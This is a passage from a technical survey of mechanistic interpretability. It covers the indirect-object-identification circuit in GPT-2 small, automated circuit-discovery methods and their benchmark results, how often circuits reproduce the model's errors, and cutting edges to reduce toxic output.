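| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | record that the word before was "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | point to the first "John" by way of "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
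| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | mostly copy names when the name movers are missing |

Some heads fit these roles only loosely. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, for instance, spread their attention over several words, and Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" members of their groups.

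### How well the circuit passed its tests

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by mean-ablating every head outside it. They took the averages from prompts with three different names, because an average over ordinary IOI prompts would still contain the information that one name is repeated. They also averaged each template separately to preserve its grammar.

The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87 per cent of the behaviour. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without any negative or backup name movers, came within 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would be better, even though it leaves out half the heads.

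Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, a word they use differently from Marks and colleagues. If a circuit $C$ contains everything the model $M$ uses, removing the same heads $K$ from both should do similar damage. With $F$ for the average logit difference, the quantity

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every choice of $K$. For random sets, and for whole groups such as all the name movers, it was small for the 26-head circuit and much larger for the simpler one. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the gap reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the full logit difference. The simpler circuit did about equally badly on this search. The 26 heads are therefore a better account of the model than the 13, but they still miss something it can use.

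To test whether the circuit included unnecessary heads, Wang and colleagues found, for each head, a set of other heads whose removal made that head matter. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24, and restoring only head 8.10 raised it to 1.01. For backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the best set they found changed the logit difference by only 0.04, about 1 per cent of the model's total.

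Wang and colleagues also tested the account on new prompts. If the model finds the right name by avoiding the repeated one, repeating both names should confuse it, so they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the prompt. The model then preferred "John" 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence was about John. This is the most persuasive of the tests, because an account that merely fitted the original prompts would not be expected to predict this result. Wang and colleagues concede, however, that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

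The circuit is still an incomplete explanation because it leaves all the MLP layers in place, and the model can't do the task without them. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The tests also average over prompts that the model nearly always gets right, so they provide little evidence about whether the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes.

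### Backup heads and the limits of single ablations

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed other heads that do the same job. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, even though path patching had shown that these three heads make the largest positive contributions to the answer.

Both measurements are right, but they measure different things. Path patching holds the other heads at their normal outputs, so it measures what the name movers contribute in an ordinary run. Ablation lets later heads change their outputs in response to the name movers' removal. After ablation, heads that had contributed a little became the main contributors. The negative name movers pushed less strongly against the right answer, and one of them, 10.7, began to push towards it.

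Wang and colleagues chose the backup name movers by their effect after the ablation, keeping eight heads whose effect exceeded 2 per cent. Four behave like ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, 11.2 attends mostly to the first "John", and 9.7 attends mostly to the second. "Backup" is a misleading name for heads 9.0 and 9.7, which can't be reacting to the ablation because they are in layer 9 and receive nothing from the name movers in layers 9 and 10.

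The cause of the compensation is unknown. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may come from dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training and so trains the network to work without them.

Ablating groups of heads helps expose such compensation, but a head that becomes important in the ablated model may do very little in the intact one. Including the backup heads in the circuit therefore does more to explain how GPT-2 small compensates for ablation than how the intact model predicts "Mary".

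### ACDC: removing one edge at a time

Tracing a circuit this way takes many rounds of patching and a good deal of judgement. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm named ACDC, for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It starts from the whole graph and works from the output back to the input. At each node it tries every incoming edge, replacing what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt. It removes the edge $e$ permanently if

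$$D(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $G$ is the full model, $H$ the circuit so far, $D$ the average KL divergence between their predictions and τ a threshold. Say τ is 0.01 and the divergence is currently 0.050. If removing an edge raises it to 0.053, the edge goes. If removing the next one then raises it from 0.053 to 0.090, that edge stays.

ACDC looks for a small set of edges that keeps predictions close to the full model's. Its threshold limits only the damage from each removal, so a hundred removals that each add 0.009 would add 0.9 in total. When the task was to complete a span of years, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in the circuit that researchers had already found by hand.

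Each test requires a run of the model, so the compute needed rises with the number of edges. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counted 11,918 runs for IOI in GPT-2 small. A model with billions of weights has millions of edges and each run takes longer, so ACDC is impractical at that size.

Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC's result also depended on the threshold, the corrupted prompts, the measure of behaviour and, in one case, the order in which the algorithm tried the edges. On IOI, it tended to miss the negative name movers. It never recovered them when the measure was logit difference, because removing a head that pushes against "Mary" improves the score. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

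Redundancy causes another problem for ACDC. If either of two routes is enough, removing the first causes no loss, but then removing the second causes a large one, so ACDC keeps whichever it tests last. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that repeated runs return different circuits that work equally well.

### EAP: estimating every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the thousands of separate runs with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), predicts how much the logit difference $L$ would change if an edge carried its corrupted value $z'$ instead of its clean value $z$:

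$$\Delta L \approx (z' - z) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

If an activation changes by 0.5 and the logit difference has a slope of −2 with respect to that activation, the predicted change in the logit difference is 0.5 × (−2) = −1.0. Real edges carry many numbers, so the method multiplies each number's change by its slope and adds up the results.

A researcher can score all the edges at once with one run on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. The researcher then keeps the edges whose scores are largest in absolute value. This method ranks edges by their separate effects and doesn't check whether the chosen edges work together.

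Syed and colleagues tested EAP and ACDC against circuits found by hand for three tasks, and EAP recovered the known edges better on two of them. This was surprising because EAP's estimates were poor. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, they explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the effects measured by real patching, and they tended to be about double the measured effects. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better circuits than EAP alone.

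EAP typically fails where the slope at the clean activation poorly predicts how the measure changes farther from that activation. The Taylor approximation that Khakzar and colleagues tried on image classifiers has the same weakness. EAP also can't use KL divergence as its measure. On the clean run, the model's divergence from itself is 0, the lowest possible value, so every slope is also 0.

### EAP-IG: averaging along the way

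Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by combining EAP with integrated gradients. No sentence lies halfway between "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", but the model turns each token into a list of numbers, an embedding, and it is possible to blend those. EAP-IG runs the model on several blends and averages the slopes:

$$\Delta L \approx (z' - z) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial z}$$

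Here $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the number of blends. Suppose there are five blends, and the slopes from the most corrupted to the fully clean input are −2, −2, −1, 0 and 0. Their average is −1, so an edge with an activation change of 0.5 scores −0.5. EAP would use only the last slope and score the edge 0.

Hanna and colleagues found that five blends were enough, so the method takes roughly five times as much compute as EAP, which is still very little. They compared the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The methods differed most on matching verbs to subjects and naming a word's category, such as "gems" for diamonds. On the verb task, EAP's circuits were entirely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. This was partly because EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, and much of the model depends on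 that edge.

IOI was harder for both EAP and EAP-IG. When faithfulness was measured by logit difference, their circuits levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits built from actual patching effects soon exceeded 0.8. Both methods score each edge with the rest of the network intact, so they can't account for backup routes.

The study also undermines the use of overlap with circuits found by hand to score methods, as Syed and colleagues and Conmy and colleagues had done. The circuits for naming categories and for matching capitals to countries had a node overlap of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Circuits with moderate overlap can differ this much in faithfulness because a single missing edge can matter more than dozens of shared ones.

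### Edge Pruning: learning a mask

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, search over all the edges together. Each edge gets a mask value between 0 and 1 that mixes its clean and corrupted activations. If an edge would carry 4 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, a mask value of 0.8 makes it carry 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. Gradient descent adjusts the mask values while the model's weights stay fixed, much as distillation guided routing adjusts the gates on an image classifier's channels. The loss is

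$$\mathcal{L} = D_{KL} + \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2$$

The first term keeps the circuit's predictions close to the model's. The others penalise the circuit when its current sparsity $s$ falls short of a target sparsity $t$. During training, the method raises the target and, where necessary, the weights λ. At the end, it rounds each mask value to 0 or 1.

On a version of IOI with 30 templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit as faithful as the next-best method's, with 2.65 times fewer edges. It also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers compiled from known programs. Bhaskar and colleagues then applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, on a task of evaluating logical expressions. They found one circuit for prompts with written instructions and another for prompts with worked examples. Each had roughly 1,500 edges, about 0.04 per cent of the total,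 and matched the full model's performance.

The method needs a full training run for each behaviour. It needs a lot of memory because each part of the network receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the computer must store those outputs separately instead of as one running sum. Training can also stall at large circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues reached small ones only after they added masks over whole nodes, which remove many edges at once.

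As with the pathways in image classifiers, optimisation can find a set of edges that performs the task even if the trained model doesn't rely on it. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by running an older mask-learning method on control networks whose trained weights they had reset. The method still improved its score, especially with zero ablation. This suggests that Edge Pruning may have the same problem, but doesn't test it directly, because the older method masked nodes rather than edges.

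### Which methods lead

MIB, a benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, compares methods for finding circuits on IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions in four language models. Both of its scores summarise faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. CPR, the area under the faithfulness curve, is used when the goal is to find parts that help performance. CMD, the area between that curve and 1, is used when the goal is to explain what the model does.

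*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports an open competition on the benchmark. The table gives CMD scores from both studies, and lower is better. A dash means nobody reported a score, often because calculating it would have taken too much compute.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
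|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – |
| Integrated gradients on nodes | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
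| EAP-IG, stable edges only | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | – | – |

Of the methods that Mueller and colleagues tested, the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs did best on average. Blending each layer's activations instead works about as well but takes longer, because the running time grows with the number of layers. Choosing whole nodes does much worse, probably because including a node also includes all its outgoing edges.

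Real patching came first on IOI in GPT-2 small but did badly in Qwen, even though it measures exactly what EAP and EAP-IG only approximate. In a model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known IOI circuit, it ranked the true edges worse than chance. This may be partly because they used fewer examples for real patching, which is very slow. Exact measurements of individual edges can also be a poor guide to the effect of removing thousands at once.

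Two of the three competing teams found better ways to use existing scores. The hybrid ensemble averages the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and an Edge Pruning run that starts from EAP-IG's results. It had the best CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small, 2.43 compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs, but its team tested it only on GPT-2 small and Qwen. The second team's method keeps only stable edges by recalculating the scores on many resamples of the prompts and discarding any edge whose effect changes sign. It also reserves a share of the circuit for edges that help the right answer. This method had some of the best CMD scores but failed badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama. The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges, which worked well on IOI in GPT-2 small (a CMD of 0.02) but badly in Qwen (0.57).

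EAP-IG with a more careful choice of edges is the strongest general option on this benchmark, but no method is best on every task. Plain EAP beats both basic versions of EAP-IG on the harder science questions, where the stable-edges entry has no score. On IOI, most of the edge methods now score within a hundredth or two of each other, so the task is a poor way to compare them.

Other work keeps EAP's formula but changes the backward pass. *RelP* (2025) replaces gradients with relevance scores, computed with special rules for parts of the network where the local slope is misleading, such as nonlinear functions. On 100 IOI prompts in each of eight models, relevance scores matched the effects of real patching more closely than ordinary attribution patching did, particularly for MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues used relevance scores in place of gradients in EAP and EAP-IG on MIB, and concluded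 that they work well both for edges between whole heads and layers and for single neurons. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also changes EAP's backward pass.

All these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. Khadka's MechRL instead uses reinforcement learning to train one searcher for many behaviours. EAP-IG first scores GPT-2 small's edges and keeps the top 3,000. The searcher then removes edges in batches, or all the edges leaving one node, until it chooses to stop. Its reward rises as the circuit shrinks and falls steeply if faithfulness drops below a target. Khadka trained it on twelve variants of three tasks, including IOI, and tested it on seven other behaviours.

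The next table shows how many edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.9, and how many model runs its search took. Khadka calculates faithfulness from KL divergence. EAP-IG needs no further runs after it computes its scores.

| Task | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 edges, 11,918 runs | 1,000 edges | 1,123 edges, 2,528 runs |
| Spans of years | 84 edges, 4,383 runs | 100 edges | 464 edges, 2,529 runs |
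| Matching pronouns to names | 67 edges, 4,155 runs | 100 edges | 390 edges, 2,422 runs |
| Simple syllogisms | 108 edges, 7,682 runs | not reached with 3,000 edges | 290 edges, 2,446 runs |

ACDC, which MIB's comparison left out, found the smallest circuit on nine of Khadka's ten tasks. It is still a good choice for a small model if the researcher has enough compute for the runs.

MechRL isn't the best on either circuit size or number of runs, and its run counts leave out about 600,000 runs used in training. Adapting the searcher to the pronoun and syllogism tasks took about 40,000 more runs each. Without that adaptation, it still found circuits with a faithfulness between 0.83 and nearly 1 on behaviours it wasn't trained on, so some of what it learned about pruning carries over. But it can't recover an edge that EAP-IG has already discarded. Khadka had to leave out the copying of repeated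 sequences, the best-known function of induction heads, because a faithful circuit for it needed a starting set of about 16,000 edges.

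## Why the name-picking circuit misses the model's errors

Given the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small wrongly prefers "Courtney" to "Sara". Zhang and colleagues, who proposed exact error agreement, found 884 such mistakes in 100,000 prompts. They also found that circuits for the task usually give the right name on these prompts.

### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

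Suppose a model is wrong on 1 prompt in 100 and a circuit is always right. The two agree on 99 per cent of the prompts, although the circuit explains none of the model's errors. Comparing their average logit differences doesn't reveal the problem either. If the model scores 3.6 on each of the 99 prompts and −0.5 on the last, its average is 3.559. A circuit that scores 3.6 on the 99 and 0.5 on the last averages 3.569. If the empty circuit scores 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 1.003.

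Zhang and colleagues therefore score the two groups of prompts separately. Write $y$ for the correct answer, $\hat y_M$ for the candidate answer to which the model gives the highest logit, and $\hat y_C$ for the circuit's choice. Then

$$A_{\text{ok}} = \Pr(\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M = y), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = \Pr(\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M \neq y)$$

The first quantity is correct agreement and the second is exact error agreement. Both compare the circuit's output with the model's and use the correct answer only to sort the prompts. If the circuit and the model make different mistakes, that also counts as disagreement.

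On IOI, the candidates are the two names in the prompt, so there is only one possible wrong answer. If the circuit doesn't reproduce one of the model's errors, it must have picked the correct name. Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the errors on average.

### The gap on the name task

Zhang and colleagues tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had traced by hand, along with circuits from three automated methods, ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. They set all three methods to match the model's output probabilities, whether or not the model was right. The table gives the two kinds of agreement as percentages.

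| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness, mean ablation | Correct / error agreement, mean ablation | Faithfulness, resample ablation | Correct / error agreement, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traced by hand | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5 / 15.2 | 0.64 | 91.2 / 40.6 |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3 / 11.8 | 0.89 | 91.5 / 24.8 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1 / 41.7 | 0.91 | 97.8 / 51.4 |
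| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.49 | 98.3 / 11.4 | 1.00 | 93.7 / 17.6 |

Under mean ablation, the circuits reproduced 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the model's correct answers but only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of its errors. The circuit that reproduced the most errors contains a fifth of the model's edges. Edge Pruning's circuit has almost perfect faithfulness under resample ablation, yet it reproduces fewer than one in five of the errors. Under optimal ablation, the hand-traced circuit still reproduced only 10.0 per cent of the errors.

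Resample ablation raises the hand-traced circuit's error agreement to 40.6 per cent, but the circuit then gets about one in eleven of the cases that the model answers correctly wrong. A circuit that errs more often will match more of the model's errors by chance, so some of the increase in agreement may be accidental.

Miller and colleagues had earlier scored the hand-traced circuit on each prompt separately and found a wide spread that the average concealed, with a few prompts scoring tens of thousands of per cent. Scores that extreme can occur when the model gives the two names nearly equal logits, because the calculation divides by the difference between them.

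A circuit can be more accurate than the model because ablation also removes misleading information. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the hand-traced circuit on prompts that repeat both names, similar to those Wang and colleagues had used to mislead the model. In one prompt, John and Mary go to a store, Mary is happy, and John gives someone a drink. The model's average logit difference fell from 3.48 on ordinary prompts to 2.12, while the circuit's fell only from 3.12 to 2.72. With a third "Mary" in the prompt, the model's difference was 1.23 and the circuit's was 3.17.

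In the intact model, S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the circuit, the heads that detect repeats are active only at the second "John", so head 8.6 attends mainly to "John" and steers the name movers away from that name. The test procedure therefore causes the circuit to give the right answer.

### Function arguments and science questions

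The gap is less uniform on other tasks. In the docstring task, a small four-layer model has to name the next argument in a Python function's documentation. It gets 35 per cent of the prompts wrong, which leaves many errors to examine, and with 14 candidates to choose from, a circuit is unlikely to give the same wrong answer by chance.

| Docstring circuit | Ablation | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
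|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traced by hand, 8 heads | mean | 1.02 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Traced by hand, 8 heads | resample | 0.77 | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| EAP-IG, 500 edges | mean | 0.65 | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| EAP-IG, 500 edges | resample | 0.84 | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| EAP-IG, 500 edges | optimal | 1.04 | 89.9% | 60.0% |

For the hand-traced circuit, resampling shrinks the gap from 41 points to 8, almost entirely because the circuit reproduces fewer correct answers. Under mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit reproduces over two thirds of the errors and a slightly smaller share of the correct answers. This setting also has the lowest faithfulness, so a researcher choosing by faithfulness would have rejected the setting in which the circuit reproduces errors best.

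Zhang and colleagues also ran EAP-IG on six pairings of a model and a task from the MIB benchmark. One pairs Gemma 2 2B with the harder science questions, about 40 per cent of which the model gets wrong. A circuit with 1 per cent of the model's edges reproduced 80.3 per cent of the model's correct answers and 54.4 per cent of its errors. Averaged over circuit sizes, faithfulness on this pairing is close to ideal, with a CMD of 0.05.

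The measure requires enough model errors to analyze. Zhang and colleagues left out MIB's addition and simple multiple-choice tasks because the models made only seven errors on the addition test questions and five on the multiple-choice ones. The models made 56 errors on the subtraction task, which they kept.

### Rare errors, narrow margins and a bias towards one name

The search methods may miss errors because the prompts they use produce so few. The model erred on only 135 of the 13,000 IOI prompts used to find the circuits, so a circuit could miss those errors with little effect on its average score. Common practice can make errors even rarer. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, checks before a search that the model answers correctly often enough. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate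 IOI circuit for each prompt, but only for prompts that the model gets right.

The rarity of errors can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma got 38.4 per cent of the questions used to find its science circuits wrong and the gap remained. Zhang and colleagues also reran ACDC on IOI with errors carrying half of the total weight. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent on errors, but fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent on correct answers. At the error rate in the test prompts, the new circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors per 100,000 prompts and about 7,600 fewer correct answers. A search on 500 errors and 500 correct prompts gave a similar trade-off, with the circuit reproducing 44.2 per cent of errors and 91.4 per cent of correct answers.

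Narrow margins are a more serious rival explanation. When a model errs, its top two answers are often nearly tied, so a small disturbance from ablation could reverse them. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired errors with correctly answered prompts whose margins matched to within 0.1 logits, finding partners for 805 of the 884 IOI errors. On these pairs, the hand-traced circuit still reproduced 94.9 per cent of the correct answers and 14.8 per cent of the errors under mean ablation. The gap between these two rates shrank from 57 points to 40 for the EAP-IG circuit, but every IOI circuit kept a gap under every kind of ablation.

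On the science questions, margins explain much more of the gap between correct answers and errors. A circuit with 2 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's edges reproduced 80.0 per cent of its correct answers to the harder questions and 54.9 per cent of its errors. But it reproduced only 46.7 per cent of the correct answers whose margins were as narrow as those of the errors. The circuit often fails to reproduce close decisions, whether right or wrong, so the raw gap is weak evidence that it misses errors specifically. For Gemma on the easier questions, however, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at several circuit sizes after correct answers and errors were matched by margin.

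A circuit might also reproduce errors through a bias. Every IOI error is a choice of the repeated name, so adding a constant to that name's logit will reproduce some errors without explaining where they come from. Zhang and colleagues used such a bias as a control. When they ablated with values from prompts that the model gets wrong, error agreement rose, but a constant bias raised it at least as much.

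### Adding the missing heads

If the circuit lacks the parts that cause errors, restoring them should bring the errors back. Zhang and colleagues started from the hand-traced circuit, $C_0$, and considered 144 heads at 25 kinds of position, such as the final word or the first mention of a name. Leaving out the 26 nodes already in the circuit, that gave 3,574 possible additions. Their search looked for the extension $C$ with the highest value of

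$$J(C) = A_{\text{err}}(C) - 8\,\big[A_{\text{ok}}(C_0) - A_{\text{ok}}(C) - 0.005\big]_+ - \lambda P(C)$$

where $P$ is the average number of added head outputs per prompt. The bracket counts only when correct agreement has fallen by more than half a percentage point. If it falls by 1.5 points, the excess is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.08, which cancels a gain of eight points in error agreement.

In each round, the researchers used gradients to rank the possible additions, then ran the circuit with the top few added singly, in pairs and in batches. Afterwards they trimmed the result to the smallest extension that kept at least 90 per cent of the best improvement on separate prompts. This extension adds 63 nodes, making the circuit more than three times its original size.

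On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, the original circuit reproduced 32 errors (14.2 per cent) and the extended one 169 (75.1 per cent). On the prompts the model answered correctly, agreement fell from 99.34 to 98.93 per cent, so the extended circuit matched 106 fewer correct answers and 137 more errors. Comparable random extensions reproduced between 17 and 41 per cent of the errors. A bias towards the repeated name, set to lose the same number of correct answers, reproduced 20.4 per cent. The improvement therefore depends heavily on which nodes are added.

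The extension also helped under resample ablation, which the search hadn't used. Agreement on errors rose from 40.9 to 60.9 per cent, and agreement on correct answers rose from 91.4 to 97.7 per cent. The loss in correct answers is less certain, since it was 0.85 points on a further 5,200 prompts, more than the search was meant to allow.

### Two routes to the wrong name

Zhang and colleagues then traced how the added nodes produce the 137 newly reproduced errors. They found two computations that had been left out of the circuit, both of which act through heads already in it.

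One pathway to the errors starts at the object that changes hands. In the prompt about Sara and Courtney, added heads read "bone" and alter the queries of the S-inhibition heads. This changes the signal that the S-inhibition heads pass on from the second "Courtney", so the name movers attend more to "Courtney" and copy the wrong name. To test this, the researchers patched the change in the S-inhibition heads' signal from the repeated name into the name movers' queries in the original circuit, leaving everything else about the name movers' attention fixed. The original circuit then gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

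One experiment tested the role of the object by replacing what the added heads read at its position with what they would have read from "snack". The rest of the prompt and the heads' attention stayed the same. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. Repeating the swap while holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs at their earlier values removed 68 of those corrections. The other 39 remained, so the object must also influence the answer by some other route. Nobody has established which property of the object matters.

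The original account gives the object no role. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had already found reason to doubt this. They tested the IOI circuit with resample ablation and measured its KL divergence from the model, which averaged 0.59 when the corrupted prompt kept the same object and place, and 5.15 when these could differ. Six of the ten worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, so they suggested that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The other four involved a basketball, so romance is at most a partial explanation. The model gave the right name in all ten cases and the circuit's top answer was wrong in eight, the reverse of the failures that Zhang and colleagues traced.

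For the other computation, the extension restores five heads in the first layer (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10) at the correct name's position. These heads and later MLP layers change the keys that the name movers match against their queries. In one prompt where the answer should be "Katie", the name movers retrieve "Katie" less, and the negative name movers, which lower the score of whatever they retrieve, retrieve it more. Both changes favour the wrong answer, "Vanessa". Patching only the keys at the correct name's position reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while patching them only at the repeated name or only at the remaining positions reproduced none.

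Wang and colleagues looked for influences on the name movers' queries but not their keys, because they reasoned that a name so early in the sentence would carry little information about the task. That seems a fair guess for explaining correct answers, but it excluded one source of the model's errors.

The two routes overlap. The sum of 120 and 35 exceeds 137 by 18, so at least 18 errors respond to either patch alone. The counts cover only errors that the extension had newly reproduced, and they come from circuits in which most heads are ablated. They are good evidence of how the extended circuit goes wrong but weaker evidence about the intact model, where other heads could add to these effects or counteract them. The extended circuit still does not reproduce 56 of the 225 errors.

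In these traced cases, the heads that normally find the right name produce the wrong one because their inputs have changed. Removing the S-inhibition heads or name movers on IOI would therefore also damage the correct answers. Errors on other tasks may have a different structure. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models match brackets, attributes mistakes to unreliable heads and neurons that outweigh the reliable ones. Removing the unreliable parts, the kind of target Liu and colleagues search for with their error circuits, might fix such mistakes. Zhang and colleagues traced no errors in the docstring model or on the science questions, so it isn't known which pattern those errors follow.

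## Removing toxic text and editing stored facts at the located place

If a few connections in a model carry an unwanted behaviour, cutting them should stop it without retraining. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) ran an early test of this idea on GPT-2 small, which tends to continue offensive text with more of the same. They call their method targeted edge ablation.

### Cutting 12 edges out of GPT-2

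Li and colleagues first rewrite the model as the graph with 11,611 edges, whose 158 nodes are the input, the output, 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. They then learn a mask over the edges, of the kind that Edge Pruning later used to preserve a behaviour. A mask value of 0 replaces what the edge carries with either zero or the sender's average. All mask values start at 1, which leaves the model unchanged, and gradient descent adjusts them to minimise

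$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{toxic}} + \lambda R$$

Each $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The ordinary text is 10,000 samples from the web. The toxic text is posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board that an automatic classifier rated above 0.9 for toxicity. With α at 0.2, the search accepts a rise of up to 0.2 in the loss on ordinary text for each rise of 1 in the loss on toxic text. $R$ penalises cuts, and its weight λ grows during training, so the search first finds cuts that work and then drops those that aren't needed.

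After the search, Li and colleagues round each mask value to 0 or 1 and run the model with the chosen edges ablated. The search with zero ablation cut 12 edges, about 0.1 per cent of the total. A second search, with mean ablation, cut 84 edges.

| Model | Toxicity of continuations | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after a toxic passage |
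|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.95 | 4.26 | 4.62 |
| 12 edges cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.03 | 4.28 | 4.62 |
| 84 edges cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.90 | 4.18 | 4.52 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.82 | 4.24 | 7.40 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 5.36 | 4.43 | 4.73 |

A second classifier scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. The worst prompts were those for which the original model's continuation scored above 0.9. Fine-tuning adjusted all the weights to balance the same two losses. Task arithmetic trained a copy of the model to be more toxic and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights.

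Cutting 12 edges lowered average toxicity by more than a quarter and barely affected ordinary text. Fine-tuning almost eliminated toxicity, but after a toxic passage, the fine-tuned model gave the correct next token only about a sixteenth of its former probability. Gibberish also gets a low toxicity score, so some of fine-tuning's larger reduction may come from broken text.

Li and colleagues had aimed for a high loss on toxic text, but the 12 cuts raised that loss by less than 0.1, and the 84 cuts lowered it slightly. After the cuts, GPT-2 wrote toxic text less often but could still predict it about as well as before.

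The method worked better on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Using 30 examples of the digit 3, Li and colleagues cut 400 of the network's 38,000 edges. Accuracy on new 3s fell from nearly perfect to 21 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99 to 97 per cent.

### A cut is smaller than a circuit

Suppose either of two separate routes through a network is enough to produce a behaviour, and each route has three edges in a row. The circuit is all six edges, but a researcher can stop the behaviour by cutting just one edge on each route, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 possible pairs. A search that penalises cuts will return one of these pairs and leave out the other four edges.

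The two edges are necessary for the behaviour, which disappears without them, but they fail the test of faithfulness because they can't produce anything on their own. We can also learn little from their position about where the behaviour starts, since a cut just before the output works as well as one at the beginning of the route. Li and colleagues don't compare their 12 edges with other sets of 12, so their result doesn't show how many other cuts would have worked.

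### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

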